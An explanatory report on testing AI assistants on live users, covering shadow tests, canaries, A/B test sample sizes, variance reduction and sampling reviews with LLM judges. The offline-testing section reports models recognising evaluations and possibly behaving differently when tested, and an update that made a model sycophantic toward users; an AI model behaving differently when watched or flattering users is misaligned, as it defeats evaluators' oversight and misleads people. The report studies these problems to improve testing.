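# Testing AI systems on real users: cost, harm, reproducibility, privacy and attribution

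## What a live test is and what it can show that an offline test cannot

A live test of an AI system is any test in which the candidate, meaning the new or changed model, prompt or component, handles current requests from real users. An offline test runs the system on stored prompts or prompts written for the test, and no real user receives the output. Companies that operate chatbots, coding assistants or customer-service agents generally use both. They screen candidates offline first, then try the remaining ones on part of their traffic.

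A hypothetical company has a support assistant that handles 200,000 conversations a day. Customers complain about 2% of them, or 4,000 a day. The company has written a new system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. The new prompt asks for shorter answers, and the company wants to know whether to adopt it. The digital bank Nubank runs a comparable assistant for more than 100 million customers and has published a good deal about how it tests the assistant.

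### The path of a request

Suppose a customer writes that a bank card has not arrived. The product's software places the system prompt before the message and adds whatever its memory holds about the customer. A retrieval step searches the company's help pages and adds the relevant passages. The model receives all of this as one long text. It may answer at once or first call tools, which are software that can track the parcel or order a replacement card. The serving hardware and software determine the model's speed and numerical format. The answer appears on the customer's screen, and the customer replies, gives up, asks for a human or complains.

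The company can change any of these parts and leave the rest alone. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes Nubank's agents as a set of instructions, step-by-step routines, reply templates, tool descriptions and a working memory, each with its own version number. The parts also interact. When Nubank built its card-delivery agent on GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.1, GPT-5 failed to look up customer data before replying because it had no instruction to do so. GPT-4.1 had inferred the need from context. Adding one instruction fixed the problem. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the Chinese delivery company Meituan, business policies, tool formats and prompts keep changing around the model, so behaviour that was correct under one configuration can be wrong under the next.

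A product can get worse while its model stays the same. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, reported that its answers had deteriorated. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the reports to three changes: a lower default for how much the model reasons, a faulty routine that deleted earlier reasoning from resumed sessions, and a new line in the system prompt. The company's programming interface, which gives other developers direct access to its models, was unaffected, so a test of the model alone would have missed these changes.

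### The kinds of test

The table applies each kind of test to the new system prompt.

| Test | Where the requests come from | Who sees the candidate's answers | What the company can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluation | Stored or written prompts | No user | Whether the answers meet standards that somebody set in advance |
| Shadow test | Copies of current requests | No user; customers see only the old version's answers | Speed, cost, errors and the wording of answers on real requests |
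| Canary | A small share of current traffic, such as 1% | The customers in that share | Whether the candidate has an obvious fault |
| A/B test | Current traffic, split at random between old and new | The customers in the candidate's arm (the group that gets the new version) | The candidate's effect on complaints, satisfaction and other outcomes |
| Staged rollout | A share of traffic that grows in steps, each conditional on the last | More customers at each step, and in the end all of them | Faults that show only at scale or in less common uses |

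A shadow test carries little risk and gives precise comparisons, since both versions answer the same requests from the same people. As Microsoft's *How to Evaluate LLMs* explains, it cannot measure anything that depends on a user's response, because no user experiences the new version. In a support conversation, the customer's second message responds to the old version's answer, so the test can fairly assess the new version only one turn at a time. If the new version can use tools, it needs a further precaution to keep it from duplicating real actions, such as ordering a second replacement card.

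Canaries and A/B tests have different purposes, although they are similar enough that Google's *Canarying Releases* describes a canary as effectively a form of A/B test. A canary checks whether a new version breaks anything. At 1% of traffic, the example's canary would handle 2,000 conversations a day, or about 80 an hour, so if the new prompt caused half of them to fail, the engineers would see it within the hour. An A/B test estimates how much better or worse the new version is. Random assignment makes the two groups alike in everything except the version they get, so a difference too large for chance must come from the version. Small differences take time to establish. According to *Canary Release*, an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, an A/B test takes days, while a canary takes minutes or hours.

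One release often passes through several of these. Nubank launched each variant of its card-delivery agent at 1% of traffic and then increased the share, while measuring customer satisfaction and the proportion of customers who didn't need a human.

### Where offline tests fall short

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) identifies three weaknesses in offline tests: they cover too little of real use, their prompts are unrepresentative, and models can often recognise them as tests.

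The Claude Code case illustrates the problem of coverage and involves a change much like the one in the worked example. The new line in the system prompt told the model to keep its final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic tested the line internally for several weeks, found no regression in the evaluations it ran, and released it. After users complained, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines of the prompt one by one, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. An offline test could therefore detect the fault, but Anthropic had not included that test before the release.

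Unrepresentative prompts are a separate problem, and adding more prompts of the same kind will not fix it. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compared real conversations at Nubank with ones in which a language model played the customer. The customer wrote at most 50 words in total in 89.0% of the real conversations, but in only 22.4% of the simulated ones. A prompt tuned on simulated customers may do badly with real customers who write much less. Deliberately hard prompts distort results in another way. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) examined kinds of forbidden content whose frequency in ChatGPT changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Scores on prompts that had provoked failures before predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

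To measure recognition, the same researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Many of the cues were crude, such as exam-style questions. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on a more varied collection. They scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation. Within each commercial family, the newest model scored highest.

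The evidence is mixed on whether models that can spot a test when asked also behave differently in one. About 13% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's transcripts from one automated assessment included remarks that it might be being tested, according to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025). For the later Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported much more frequent remarks of this kind but only modest effects on behaviour. But Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in its tests were not substantial evidence either way, Transformer reported in September 2026. The problem is most serious for tests of honesty and safety, and probably matters less for testing whether a support assistant gives the right delivery date. Using prompts from real traffic also removes most of the cues that reveal a test, which is part of the appeal of Deployment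 Simulation, OpenAI's method of replaying recorded conversations on a new model.

Even a perfect set of prompts would leave out the customer's reaction. The company in the example can count words and check facts offline, but it needs real customers to find out whether shorter answers reduce complaints. Offline scores are an uncertain guide to such outcomes. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) used a classifier at Meta to score a chat assistant's answers by how likely users were to come back. Over 113 comparisons with live experiments, the raw score confidently predicted the wrong direction 31 times. A version calibrated to live results, and frozen before these experiments ran, never did. That is encouraging for offline testing, but the calibration required live tests, and the team still treats randomised experiments as the evidence for a launch.

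Offline tests are even less likely to catch effects that nobody thought to score. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* reports that the company's teams roll back about 42% of launched experiments because a secondary measure, such as session length or crash rate, got worse. It adds that no offline evaluation had flagged those regressions. The figure appears to cover Spotify's product experiments in general, so the share may differ for changes to a language model.

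### What offline tests do better

Offline tests, however, are better for finding rare and severe failures. If the support assistant did something disastrous once in ten million conversations, the company would see the failure about every 50 days at full traffic. In a 1% canary, it would see the failure about every 5,000 days, or nearly fourteen years, and it would happen to a real customer. An offline tester can write the dangerous request directly and try a thousand variations in an afternoon. OpenAI therefore keeps adversarial tests for low-frequency, high-severity risks, and says that its replay method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

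Offline tests are also quick, and a bad candidate harms nobody. Alcobaça and colleagues screened 29 model configurations in more than 16,000 simulated conversations, far more than Nubank could sensibly have tried on customers. The simulations exposed one configuration whose serving software lacked the component that reads the model's tool calls. The team then ran its selected model in a live A/B test, where the share of customers who finished without asking for a human rose by 8.82 percentage points and satisfaction showed no significant change. When ranking four earlier versions of the agent, the simulator correctly identified the best and the worst but swapped the middle two. That may well be accurate enough to reject poor candidates, but the simulations don't test anything beyond the simulated tools, including the bank's real databases and their delays.

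*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) says that offline evaluation catches the failures a team already knows about, while online evaluation finds new ones and shifts in use. This is a sound rule of thumb, but a live test finds new failures only if the team measures something that would reveal them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The offline evaluations had looked good, and so had a small A/B test, because the people who tried the model liked it and approval was much of what the test measured. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that some expert testers, who had simply talked with the model before release, felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The company launched the update anyway and began a rollback within days.

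At Meituan, a candidate must match the deployed version on simulated cases and in an inspection of the resulting transcripts before it goes to a live comparison. A person then approves the release. Over five rounds of training, the simulated accuracy of Jiang and colleagues' model rose only from 93.0% to 94.1%, still below that of the commercial model it was meant to replace. Those results alone would have given Meituan little reason to switch, but among real users, satisfaction went from 4.6 points below the commercial model to 1.7 points above it.

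### Five obstacles

The company with the new system prompt would therefore do well to run a live test, and it will meet five difficulties:

- **Cost.** Complaints are uncommon and vary from day to day, so the company needs a great many conversations to distinguish a small rise from chance, and somebody has to review a good number of them.
- **Harm.** Customers who get the new prompt bear the consequences of its mistakes, such as a missing warning or a wrong promise of a refund.
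- **Reproducibility.** An engineer who repeats a failed request the next morning may get a perfectly good answer, because the model's output varies and the memory, help pages and tool results behind the first answer have changed.
- **Privacy.** The conversations that would explain a failure contain names, addresses and account details that the engineers may have no right to read.
- **Attribution.** If the new prompt goes out in the same week as a new model and a revised refund tool, a rise in complaints could come from any of the three, or from two of them together.

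## How many users a live test needs and what it costs

Suppose the support assistant's new system prompt would raise the complaint rate from 2.0% to 2.1%, adding 200 complaints a day. The company can't detect this by watching the daily total, because a public holiday or a batch of late deliveries could easily change it by as much. In an A/B test, such events affect both groups alike, so only chance can obscure the prompt's effect. The more conversations the test includes, the smaller the effect it can detect.

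### The sample-size rule

Each conversation is scored 1 if the customer complains and 0 if not. If the complaint rate is p, the score has variance σ² = p(1 − p), which is 0.0196 at a rate of 2%. The average over n conversations has variance σ²/n, and the difference between two arms of n conversations each has variance 2σ²/n. The square root of 2σ²/n is the standard error, the typical size of a difference that arises by chance alone.

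Two conventions then determine n. At 5% significance, the company treats a difference as real only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors in either direction, which happens by chance in 5% of tests where the prompt has no effect. At 80% power, a true effect of size δ passes that threshold in 80% of tests, and for this δ must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. So δ has to equal 2.80 standard errors. Squaring both sides and solving for n gives 15.7σ²/δ², which practitioners round up:

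n ≈ 16σ²/δ² per arm

*All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, a paper from Apple by Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), describes this as a rule of thumb widely used in academia and industry. For the support assistant, δ is 0.001, so each arm needs about 314,000 conversations. If the company split all its traffic equally between the arms, it would have them in a little over three days. Running the test for at least a week would still be wise, since people who write at weekends may differ from those who write on weekdays. The company also has to fix the length beforehand, because the rule does not allow for stopping as soon as the result looks significant.

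Halving the effect quadruples the number of conversations needed, because the rule divides by the square of the effect. The table shows how long the test would take for several effects and shares of traffic, using the variance at 2.0% throughout.

| Complaint rate rises from 2.0% to | Conversations per arm, equal arms | Half of traffic gets the new prompt | 10% gets it | 1% gets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
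| 2.5% | 12,500 | 3 hours | 8 hours | 3 days |
| 2.2% | 78,000 | 19 hours | 2.2 days | 20 days |
| 2.1% | 314,000 | 3.1 days | 8.7 days | 79 days |
| 2.02% | 7.8 million | 78 days | 218 days | 5.4 years |

The row that applies depends on the effect the company expects, and experience with websites suggests it will be small. A rise from 2.0% to 2.1% is a relative change of 5%, but Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) report in *Power Analysis is Essential* that relative effects in the thousands of A/B tests they have reviewed are typically under 1% and rarely over 2% or 3%. Changes to a language model can have much larger effects. To detect a gain like the 8.82 percentage points from Nubank's new agent, a test needs at most about 500 conversations per arm, whatever the starting rate.

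A test that is too small can also greatly exaggerate an effect. Biswas, Abell and Chacko reported in 2023 that rounding the corners of a website's buttons raised clicks by 55%, based on 919 visits. With so few visits, an apparent gain had to be at least about 50% to be statistically significant, however small the true effect was. When Kohavi and colleagues repeated the comparison on three websites with between 1.9 and 2.8 million users each, they estimated gains of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none statistically significant.

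A power of 80% is also rather lenient for a company worried about harm, because the test would miss one in five real rises of the size it was designed to detect. Raising the power to 90% increases the multiplier from 16 to 21 and lengthens the three-day test by about a day.

### Small arms and returning customers

The last column of the table shows how long a test takes when only 1% of traffic gets the new prompt. The variance of the difference between the arms is σ²(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), so when one arm is much smaller than the other, it contributes nearly all of the variance. At 1% of traffic, the new prompt handles 2,000 conversations a day and needs about 158,000, which takes 79 days. Using the other 99% as the comparison group takes about half as long as using only another 1%. A larger comparison group can't reduce the time by more than half, because even an infinitely large one would leave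 the small arm's uncertainty in place.

The 1% test exposes fewer people to the new prompt. If that prompt raises complaints to 2.1%, the equal split causes about 314 extra complaints before the test ends and the 1% test about 158, so the company would avoid roughly half the extra complaints by running a test 25 times as long. Zhou and colleagues recommend giving the new version at least 20% of the traffic, partly because the savings shrink below that share and partly because a small arm yields unreliable estimates. Very uneven splits can also make the significance test unreliable. In *Beyond Normality* (2025), one measure of viewing time, split 99 to 1, needed about 51,000 observations before the rate of false alarms came within the chosen tolerance. A 79-day test of the support assistant would collect far more observations than that, but a canary would not in its first hours.

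All these figures assume that conversations are independent, but conversations with the same customer are related. The company assigns each customer, rather than each conversation, to an arm so that nobody meets two versions of the assistant in the same week. A customer whose refund has gone missing may open five conversations and complain in each. Counting those complaints as five separate pieces of evidence, when they all come from one unhappy person, makes the result look more certain than it is.

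Zhou and colleagues correct for this by using the variance per customer. Each customer's number of complaints is compared with the number expected from the average complaint rate and that customer's number of conversations. The variance of these differences, divided by the square of the average number of conversations per customer, replaces σ², and the rule then gives the number of customers needed. In a small worked example with 4.2 sessions per user, the usual rule gave 1,440 sessions per arm, while the corrected one gave 949 users, who would produce 3,986 sessions. In a separate simulation, a test sized by the usual rule had too few users and gave false alarms 11.4% of the time instead of 5%. One real test was planned for a week on 10% of daily traffic, and the same correction lengthened it to four weeks.

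The 314,000 conversations are therefore a minimum. If each customer had three conversations and the correlation between their outcomes were 0.2, the company would need 40% more conversations. A second week of testing also adds less information than the first, because some of its conversations come from people already counted.

### Failures too rare to compare

Some failures are too rare to measure by comparing two arms. Suppose the old prompt leads the assistant to reveal another customer's address once in a million conversations. Detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 24 million conversations per arm, or 240 days of the company's entire traffic. The company can instead estimate how high the new prompt's rate could be, given that no failure has appeared so far.

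If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is close to e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3, so after n conversations without a failure, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces the bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to safety tests of AI models, where 299 trials without a failure bound the failure rate at 1%.

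For the support assistant, 30,000 conversations without a failure would put an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the failure rate. The new prompt would handle that many in 15 days at 1% of traffic, or in under four hours at full traffic. A rate of 1 in 10,000 would still mean 20 failures a day after a full release. To lower the bound to one in a million, the company would need 3 million conversations without a failure, which would take 15 days at full traffic and about four years at 1%. A single failure among the 30,000 would raise the bound to about 1.6 in 10,000. The calculation holds only if a person or a reliable check would have noticed any failure, which adds the cost of review.

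A clean run also doesn't show that the new prompt is safer than the old one. Kaur measures the strength of such evidence by how much more probable the result is under one hypothesis than under another. Thirty thousand clean conversations have a 5% chance of occurring if the failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and a 22% chance if the rate is half that. The clean run therefore favours the lower rate by only about 4.5 to 1. For rarer failures the ratio approaches 1, at which point a clean run is no evidence for either rate.

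### Reducing the noise

The variance σ² appears in the numerator of the sample-size rule, so anything that lowers it shortens the test. The most common method is CUPED, short for Controlled-experiment Using Pre-Experiment Data. Some customers complain habitually, and random assignment will by chance put slightly more of them in one arm. The company can see that imbalance in last month's records and subtract its likely contribution from the result:

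adjusted difference = (Y₁ − Y₀) − θ(X₁ − X₀)

Here Y₁ and Y₀ are the average complaint rates of the two arms during the test, and X₁ and X₀ are the same customers' averages before it. The coefficient θ is the covariance of Y and X divided by the variance of X, and it measures how strongly earlier behaviour predicts later behaviour. Because assignment is random, X₁ − X₀ is zero on average, so the adjustment doesn't bias the estimate. It reduces the variance by a share equal to the squared correlation between the quantity being adjusted and the adjustment (Deng, Kanai and colleagues, 2021, *Zero to Hero*). A correlation of 0.5 reduces the number of users needed by a quarter, from 314,000 to about 235,000, while a correlation of 0.2 reduces it by only 4%.

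The support assistant may well be nearer the second figure. Many customers have no history because they first contact support during the test, and for the rest, last month's complaint may do little to predict this month's. Charette and Boudreault (2025), in *Improving Sensitivity in A/B Tests*, write from experience at Shopify that many experiments have no earlier data, or only data unrelated to the outcome, so CUPED doesn't help. They also find CUPED too weak for measures in which a few users account for most of the total, such as spending. For these, they combine it with dropping a small share of the highest and lowest values. That is risky in a test for harm, because the extreme values may belong to the customers the change has hurt.

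The adjustment can also make an estimate less precise. One common version estimates a single θ from both arms together. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) report in *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing* that this more than tripled the standard error in about 0.1% of experiments at ByteDance. Estimating θ separately in each arm avoids the problem. They also warn about experiments in which a platform first selects a limited group of users, as it might for a risky change, and then randomises only within that group. The standard variance formula ignores the first selection and can produce too many false alarms.

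Lower variance doesn't guarantee a clearer result. In *Variance Reduction in Ratio Metrics for Efficient Online Experiments*, Baweja, Pokharna and colleagues (2024) reanalysed 13 past experiments at ShareChat, an Indian social-media company, where they already knew which version was better. The outcome was the share of users who came back the next day. Adjusting for earlier values of this measure cut the variance by 72% but strengthened the evidence in only 15% of the experiments, because it also shrank the estimated effect. Adjusting with predictions from a machine-learning model cut the variance by only 46% but strengthened the evidence in 77% of the experiments, and needed about 30% less data for the same confidence. Thirteen experiments is a small sample, but the result is a good reason to try any adjustment on old tests with known outcomes before relying on it.

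Another way to reduce the number of users needed, and sometimes a far more effective one, is to leave out people whom the change cannot affect. Suppose the company rewrites only its refund instructions, which matter in 5% of conversations. The other 95% are handled the same way in both arms, so they add only noise. Deng and colleagues estimate that analyzing only the affected 5%, then scaling the result back to all users, cuts the variance about twentyfold. The company must also know which customers in the old arm would have had conversations that used the new instructions. This method doesn't help in the running example, because the new system prompt affects every conversation.

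### The bill

An A/B test adds little computing cost, since each customer still gets one answer from one version. A shadow test doubles the computing cost of each request the company copies. If inference (generating the answers) costs 2 cents per conversation, shadowing all 200,000 daily conversations adds $4,000 a day. Copying one conversation in twenty adds $200 a day and still yields 10,000 pairs of answers to compare. Using a model to grade the answers costs extra.

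Shadowing can also slow the live service. If the copies run on the same machines, they leave less capacity for the service, and customers may wait longer. The delay is worse if a careless design holds back the real answer until the copy has finished. In either case, the test may itself cause complaints. In an A/B test, customers may also complain about the wait if the candidate is slower, so the company will see the combined effect of wording and speed.

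Agents, which call tools and take many steps, are the hardest to budget for. The number of steps depends on both the model and the software around it. *DeltaSelect* (Conn, 2026) ran eight programming tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and compared the cost with that recorded when a public benchmark ran the same model on the same tasks in simpler software. Based on the published figures, the eight tasks should have cost $0.13, $0.38 and $2.04 at low, medium and high reasoning effort. They actually cost $0.32, $1.34 and $3.00, or 1.5 to 3.5 times as much. Each task ran only once in Codex, and the records do not show what caused the gap, so these ratios are not a sound basis for correcting other estimates. The results do support Conn's advice to run the current version once in the real product and budget from that.

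Instructions can change the cost even more than the surrounding software. When Conn added a set of custom skills and instructions to the same model at low effort, the cost of the eight tasks rose from $0.32 to $4.18. Thirteen rounds of testing, which cost $27.86 in total, brought it down to $1.75 with no sign of a lower score. Conn could use so few tasks by choosing ones whose results track the full benchmark. A full comparison of two other models on that benchmark had cost $3,063.63 for 898 runs. By projection, nine well-chosen tasks would have revealed the same large difference for $113.08. Detecting a small difference would take more tasks.

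The capacity a live test takes from other tests may matter more than the money spent on it. Spotify's *sample size*, an explanatory page for experimenters, points out that every test that runs longer than necessary takes up capacity another team could have used. In its example, if each test needed all the traffic, the company could run more than a hundred three-day tests a year, but only four or five 79-day tests. When several tests share a fixed pool of users, equal shares are usually wasteful. *Minimizing Type 2 Errors in an Experiment-Rich Regime via Optimal Resource Allocation* (2026) derives a division that gives every test the same chance of missing a real effect. It assigns users in proportion to variance divided by squared effect, so with the same variance, a test looking for half the effect gets four times the users.

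### Running fewer live tests

Companies can use less live traffic by rejecting weak candidates offline. Spotify says that only about 12% of its A/B tests end in the release of an improvement, although many of the others teach the team something useful. At that rate, a company runs about eight tests for each success, which takes 26 days if each test lasts three days. An offline filter that removed half of the failures and none of the successes would reduce this to fewer than five tests, or about 15 days.

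Offline tests that screen candidates before a live test also reject some good ones. Spotify cites the coding company Qodo, whose offline tests showed no improvement when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, even though the model had become much better at longer tasks. To check the filter, Spotify recommends using the same LLM judge to score answers from finished A/B tests and seeing whether the version it scored higher also did better with users.

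A more ambitious idea is to replace the users. The company would give a language model the profile of a customer, show it an answer written under the old or the new prompt, and record whether this simulated customer complains. It could repeat this a million times without troubling anybody. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, statisticians at Spotify, worked out when such a test gives the right answer for real people. The simulated customers don't have to behave exactly like real ones. The company can use past data on real customers to learn how simulated responses translate into actual complaints, and then apply that translation to the simulated test. This works under two conditions:

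- **Surrogacy.** Once the company knows a customer's profile and the simulated response, knowing which prompt the customer got must not improve the prediction of whether that customer complains. The condition fails if shorter answers annoy real people in some way that leaves the simulated response unchanged.
- **Comparability.** The relation between simulated responses and real complaints must be the same in the new test as in the data from which the company learned it, and those data must cover the kinds of cases that arise in the new test.

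Persson and colleagues tested the method on 417 old experiments from the website Upworthy, each comparing a headline that was a question with one that was not. Question headlines lowered real readers' click rate by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o mini, asked ten times per headline to predict the click rate, also predicted a drop, but one only 39% as large. After its predictions were translated with flexible statistical models, the estimated drop was 62% to 68% of the real one. Persson and colleagues describe this as closing the gap because the remaining difference could be due to chance. It could also be a real shortfall of about a third, and 417 experiments are too few to tell.

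Their main objection is that a test on simulated people is "correct only by assumption", whereas an A/B test on real people is valid because of random assignment, which the company controls. Past experiments can show that surrogacy fails, but they can't show that it will hold for a change unlike any tried before. Simulation is therefore easiest to justify for small variations on familiar changes, where the company already has a fair idea of the result.

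Evidence from one such commercial tool is also discouraging. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) evaluates a product of Dooskin's own company, Squoosh, in which a model looks at screenshots of two web pages and predicts which one won a real A/B test. Over 330 tests, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On the tests with statistically significant winners, it scored 0.11, which is consistent with chance. A more expensive model did no better. When the system answered only if its repeated votes largely agreed, its score on the significant tests rose to 0.31. A follow-up on 33 fresh predictions, which required unanimous votes, scored slightly below chance but was too small to be conclusive. Each prediction costs about 2 cents. The models are a generation old, and predicting from a screenshot is a different task from playing a customer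 in a conversation, so the result doesn't rule out better simulations.

Persson and colleagues suggest combining simulation with a small pilot on real users. The right size for the pilot depends on the cost of each user, the loss from releasing a bad version, and how unfamiliar the change is. The company might skip the pilot for a reworded greeting. Shortening every answer, however, could remove warnings that customers rely on. If the company has never tried a similar change, it would need a pilot so large that it might as well run the A/B test.

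## Checking a sample of live conversations instead of all of them

The company can count complaints automatically, but a complaint is a rough sign of a bad answer. Some customers complain because a parcel is late, and others don't notice when the assistant gives them a wrong refund date. To learn how often the assistant fails, somebody has to read conversations and compare them with the company's policies. Reading a day's 200,000 conversations at three minutes each would take 10,000 hours, or 1,250 people working eight-hour days, so the company has to review a sample and estimate the overall failure rate from it.

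### Uniform sampling

In the simplest design, every conversation has the same chance of being reviewed. If reviewers read n conversations and find failures in a share p of them, p is the estimate for all traffic, and its 95% margin of error is 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). Suppose they read 1,000 conversations and find failures in 20. The estimate is 2.0% with a margin of 0.9 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 1.1% and 2.9%. Halving the margin would take 4,000 reviews. The margin hardly depends on total traffic, so 1,000 reviews would give about the same margin to a company with two million conversations a day as to one with 200,000 a day.

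### Unequal sampling

In a uniform sample, reviewers spend nearly all their time on conversations that went well. An LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's outputs, can read every conversation and flag the ones that look wrong. Suppose it reads 100,000 conversations and flags 500. Reviewers check all of these and find 200 real failures. They also check a random 1% (995) of the other 99,500 conversations and find 3 failures.

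Simply pooling the reviews would give 203 failures in 1,495 conversations, or 13.6%, which is far too high because the reviewers deliberately read the suspicious conversations. Counting only the flagged failures would give 0.2%, which is too low. The correct method weights each reviewed conversation by the inverse of its probability of review:

estimated rate = (1/N) × Σ Yᵢ/πᵢ

N is the total number of conversations, and the sum runs over the reviewed ones. Yᵢ is 1 if conversation i was a failure and 0 if not, and πᵢ is its chance of being sampled. Flagged conversations were certain to be reviewed, so each counts once. Unflagged ones had a chance of 0.01, so each reviewed one stands for 100. The three unflagged failures therefore stand for about 300, which brings the total to 500 and the rate to 0.5%. By this estimate, the judge missed 60% of the failures. The method is right on average if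 every conversation had some chance of review and the company knows that chance. Neither condition holds if reviewers pick whatever looks interesting.

The figure of 300 is very uncertain because it rests on three conversations. One more or one fewer would have moved it by 100. The 95% interval for a count of 3 runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the number of unflagged failures could be from 60 to 880, and the overall rate from 0.26% to 1.08%. Even the conclusion that the judge missed most failures is uncertain. If it had missed exactly half of them, which would be 200, a 1% sample would still contain three or more of the missed failures about a third of the time.

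The design is also only slightly more precise than a uniform sample of 1,495 conversations, with a margin of error of roughly 0.34 points instead of 0.36. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the unflagged conversations, and reading more of the flagged ones doesn't reduce it. If the company wanted only the failure rate, it could reduce the margin to 0.29 by reviewing about 65 flagged and 1,430 unflagged conversations. The reason to read all 500 flagged conversations is that they contain 200 failures for the engineers to fix, while a uniform sample of the same total size would have contained seven or eight.

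### Correcting the judge

So far the judge has only helped to choose what people read. Its verdicts can also enter the estimate, through a method called prediction-powered inference:

estimate = judge's average over all traffic + average of (human − judge) on the reviewed sample

Suppose the judge flags 3.0% of all conversations. In a random sample of 1,000, it flags 3.1%, while human reviewers find failures in 2.2%. The judge's rate in the sample is 0.9 percentage points too high, so the estimate for all conversations is 3.0 − 0.9 = 2.1%. This is slightly lower than the reviewers' 2.2% because the judge flagged a slightly larger share of the sample than of all conversations. The method adjusts for that difference, much as CUPED adjusts for customers' earlier complaints.

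The subtraction removes the bias of a judge that is consistently too strict. The precision of the estimate depends on how often the judge and the reviewers disagree about individual conversations. In the example, the reviewers found 22 failures and the judge flagged 31 conversations, but we don't know how many conversations are in both groups, so the table shows three possibilities. The margin would be 0.91 points using the human reviews alone.

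| Of the 22 failures, the judge also flagged | Conversations on which they disagree | Margin with the judge at full weight | Margin with the judge at its best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 11 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 18 | 17 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| 12 | 29 | 1.06 | 0.81 |

In the last row, using the judge at full weight makes the estimate worse than ignoring it. Multiplying the judge's verdicts by a factor λ wherever they appear in the formula fixes this. Setting λ to 0 leaves the judge out, and setting it to 1 gives the formula above. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) describes this variant, called PPI++, as a guarantee that the judge will not increase the variance. In the middle row, the best λ is about 0.58, which makes the estimate as precise as one from about 1,850 human reviews without a judge. But the company has to estimate λ from the same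 22 failures, so it should expect a somewhat smaller gain.

Brawand and colleagues also consider a company that has a cheap judge and an expensive one. Their method decides for each item which judges to run, how to weight their verdicts and whether to ask a person, within one budget. In one test, a small and a large language model checked AI-written summaries of hospital laboratory results against the records. In this and three other tasks, the method could give narrower margins of error than a single judge, by amounts that varied with prices and budgets. The researchers created the hospital errors by altering the records, so the test doesn't show how well the judges would catch natural mistakes. The budget also excludes the cost of the fully labelled sample the method needs before it can start.

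### Sending reviewers where the judge is unsure

Active testing directs reviewers to the items whose labels would improve the estimate most. One form of it combines the weights with the correction:

estimate = (1/N) × Σ [fᵢ + (Yᵢ − fᵢ) × ξᵢ/πᵢ]

The sum now runs over all N conversations. The judge's verdict is fᵢ, and ξᵢ is 1 if a person reviewed the conversation and 0 if not. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, give the variance as

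(1/N) × [Var(Y) + E((Y − f)² × (1/π − 1))]

For a fixed number of reviews, this is smallest when a conversation's chance of review is proportional to the typical size of the judge's error on similar conversations. Nobody knows that size beforehand, so the company has to use the judge's uncertainty instead.

Choosing carefully which examples to label saves a moderate amount of labelling. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) estimated how well Llama 2 models classified text, using up to 400 labels and a second model to help choose which examples to label. Compared with random choice, this typically cut the squared error of the estimate by 25% to 50%, with a median of 32% and a maximum of about 80%. The median reduction is roughly what a random sample would achieve with one and a half times as many labels. The second model could be much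 smaller than the one being tested. A version with 7 billion parameters worked well for testing one with 70 billion.

If the judge is confidently wrong, using its ratings to choose conversations can give a less accurate estimate than choosing the same number at random. Suppose the assistant starts promising refunds that the company's policy forbids. Because the conversations are polite and fluent, the judge rates them as almost certainly fine, and the company gives each one a 1 in 1,000 chance of review. Usually the reviewers see none of them, and the estimated failure rate is too low. When they do see one, it counts as 1,000 failures, which raises the estimate by a full percentage point in a batch of 100,000 conversations. The estimate is right on average, but a single week's figure may be badly wrong.

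Li and colleagues observed this loss of precision in a survey about the 2020 US presidential election. They trained a model on little data to predict people's answers, then questioned the people about whom it was least certain. The result was less precise than if they had chosen people at random. Their solution is to mix the two schemes:

π ∝ (active π)^(1−ρ) × (uniform π)^ρ

At ρ = 0 the sampling is fully active, and at ρ = 1 it is uniform. The method chooses ρ to minimise the estimated variance, while allowing for mistakes in its estimates of the judge's errors. In tests that included GPT-4o's labels for political bias, politeness and misinformation, the mixture was essentially never worse than active or uniform sampling alone. The method depends on a sensible choice of how far off those estimates could be.

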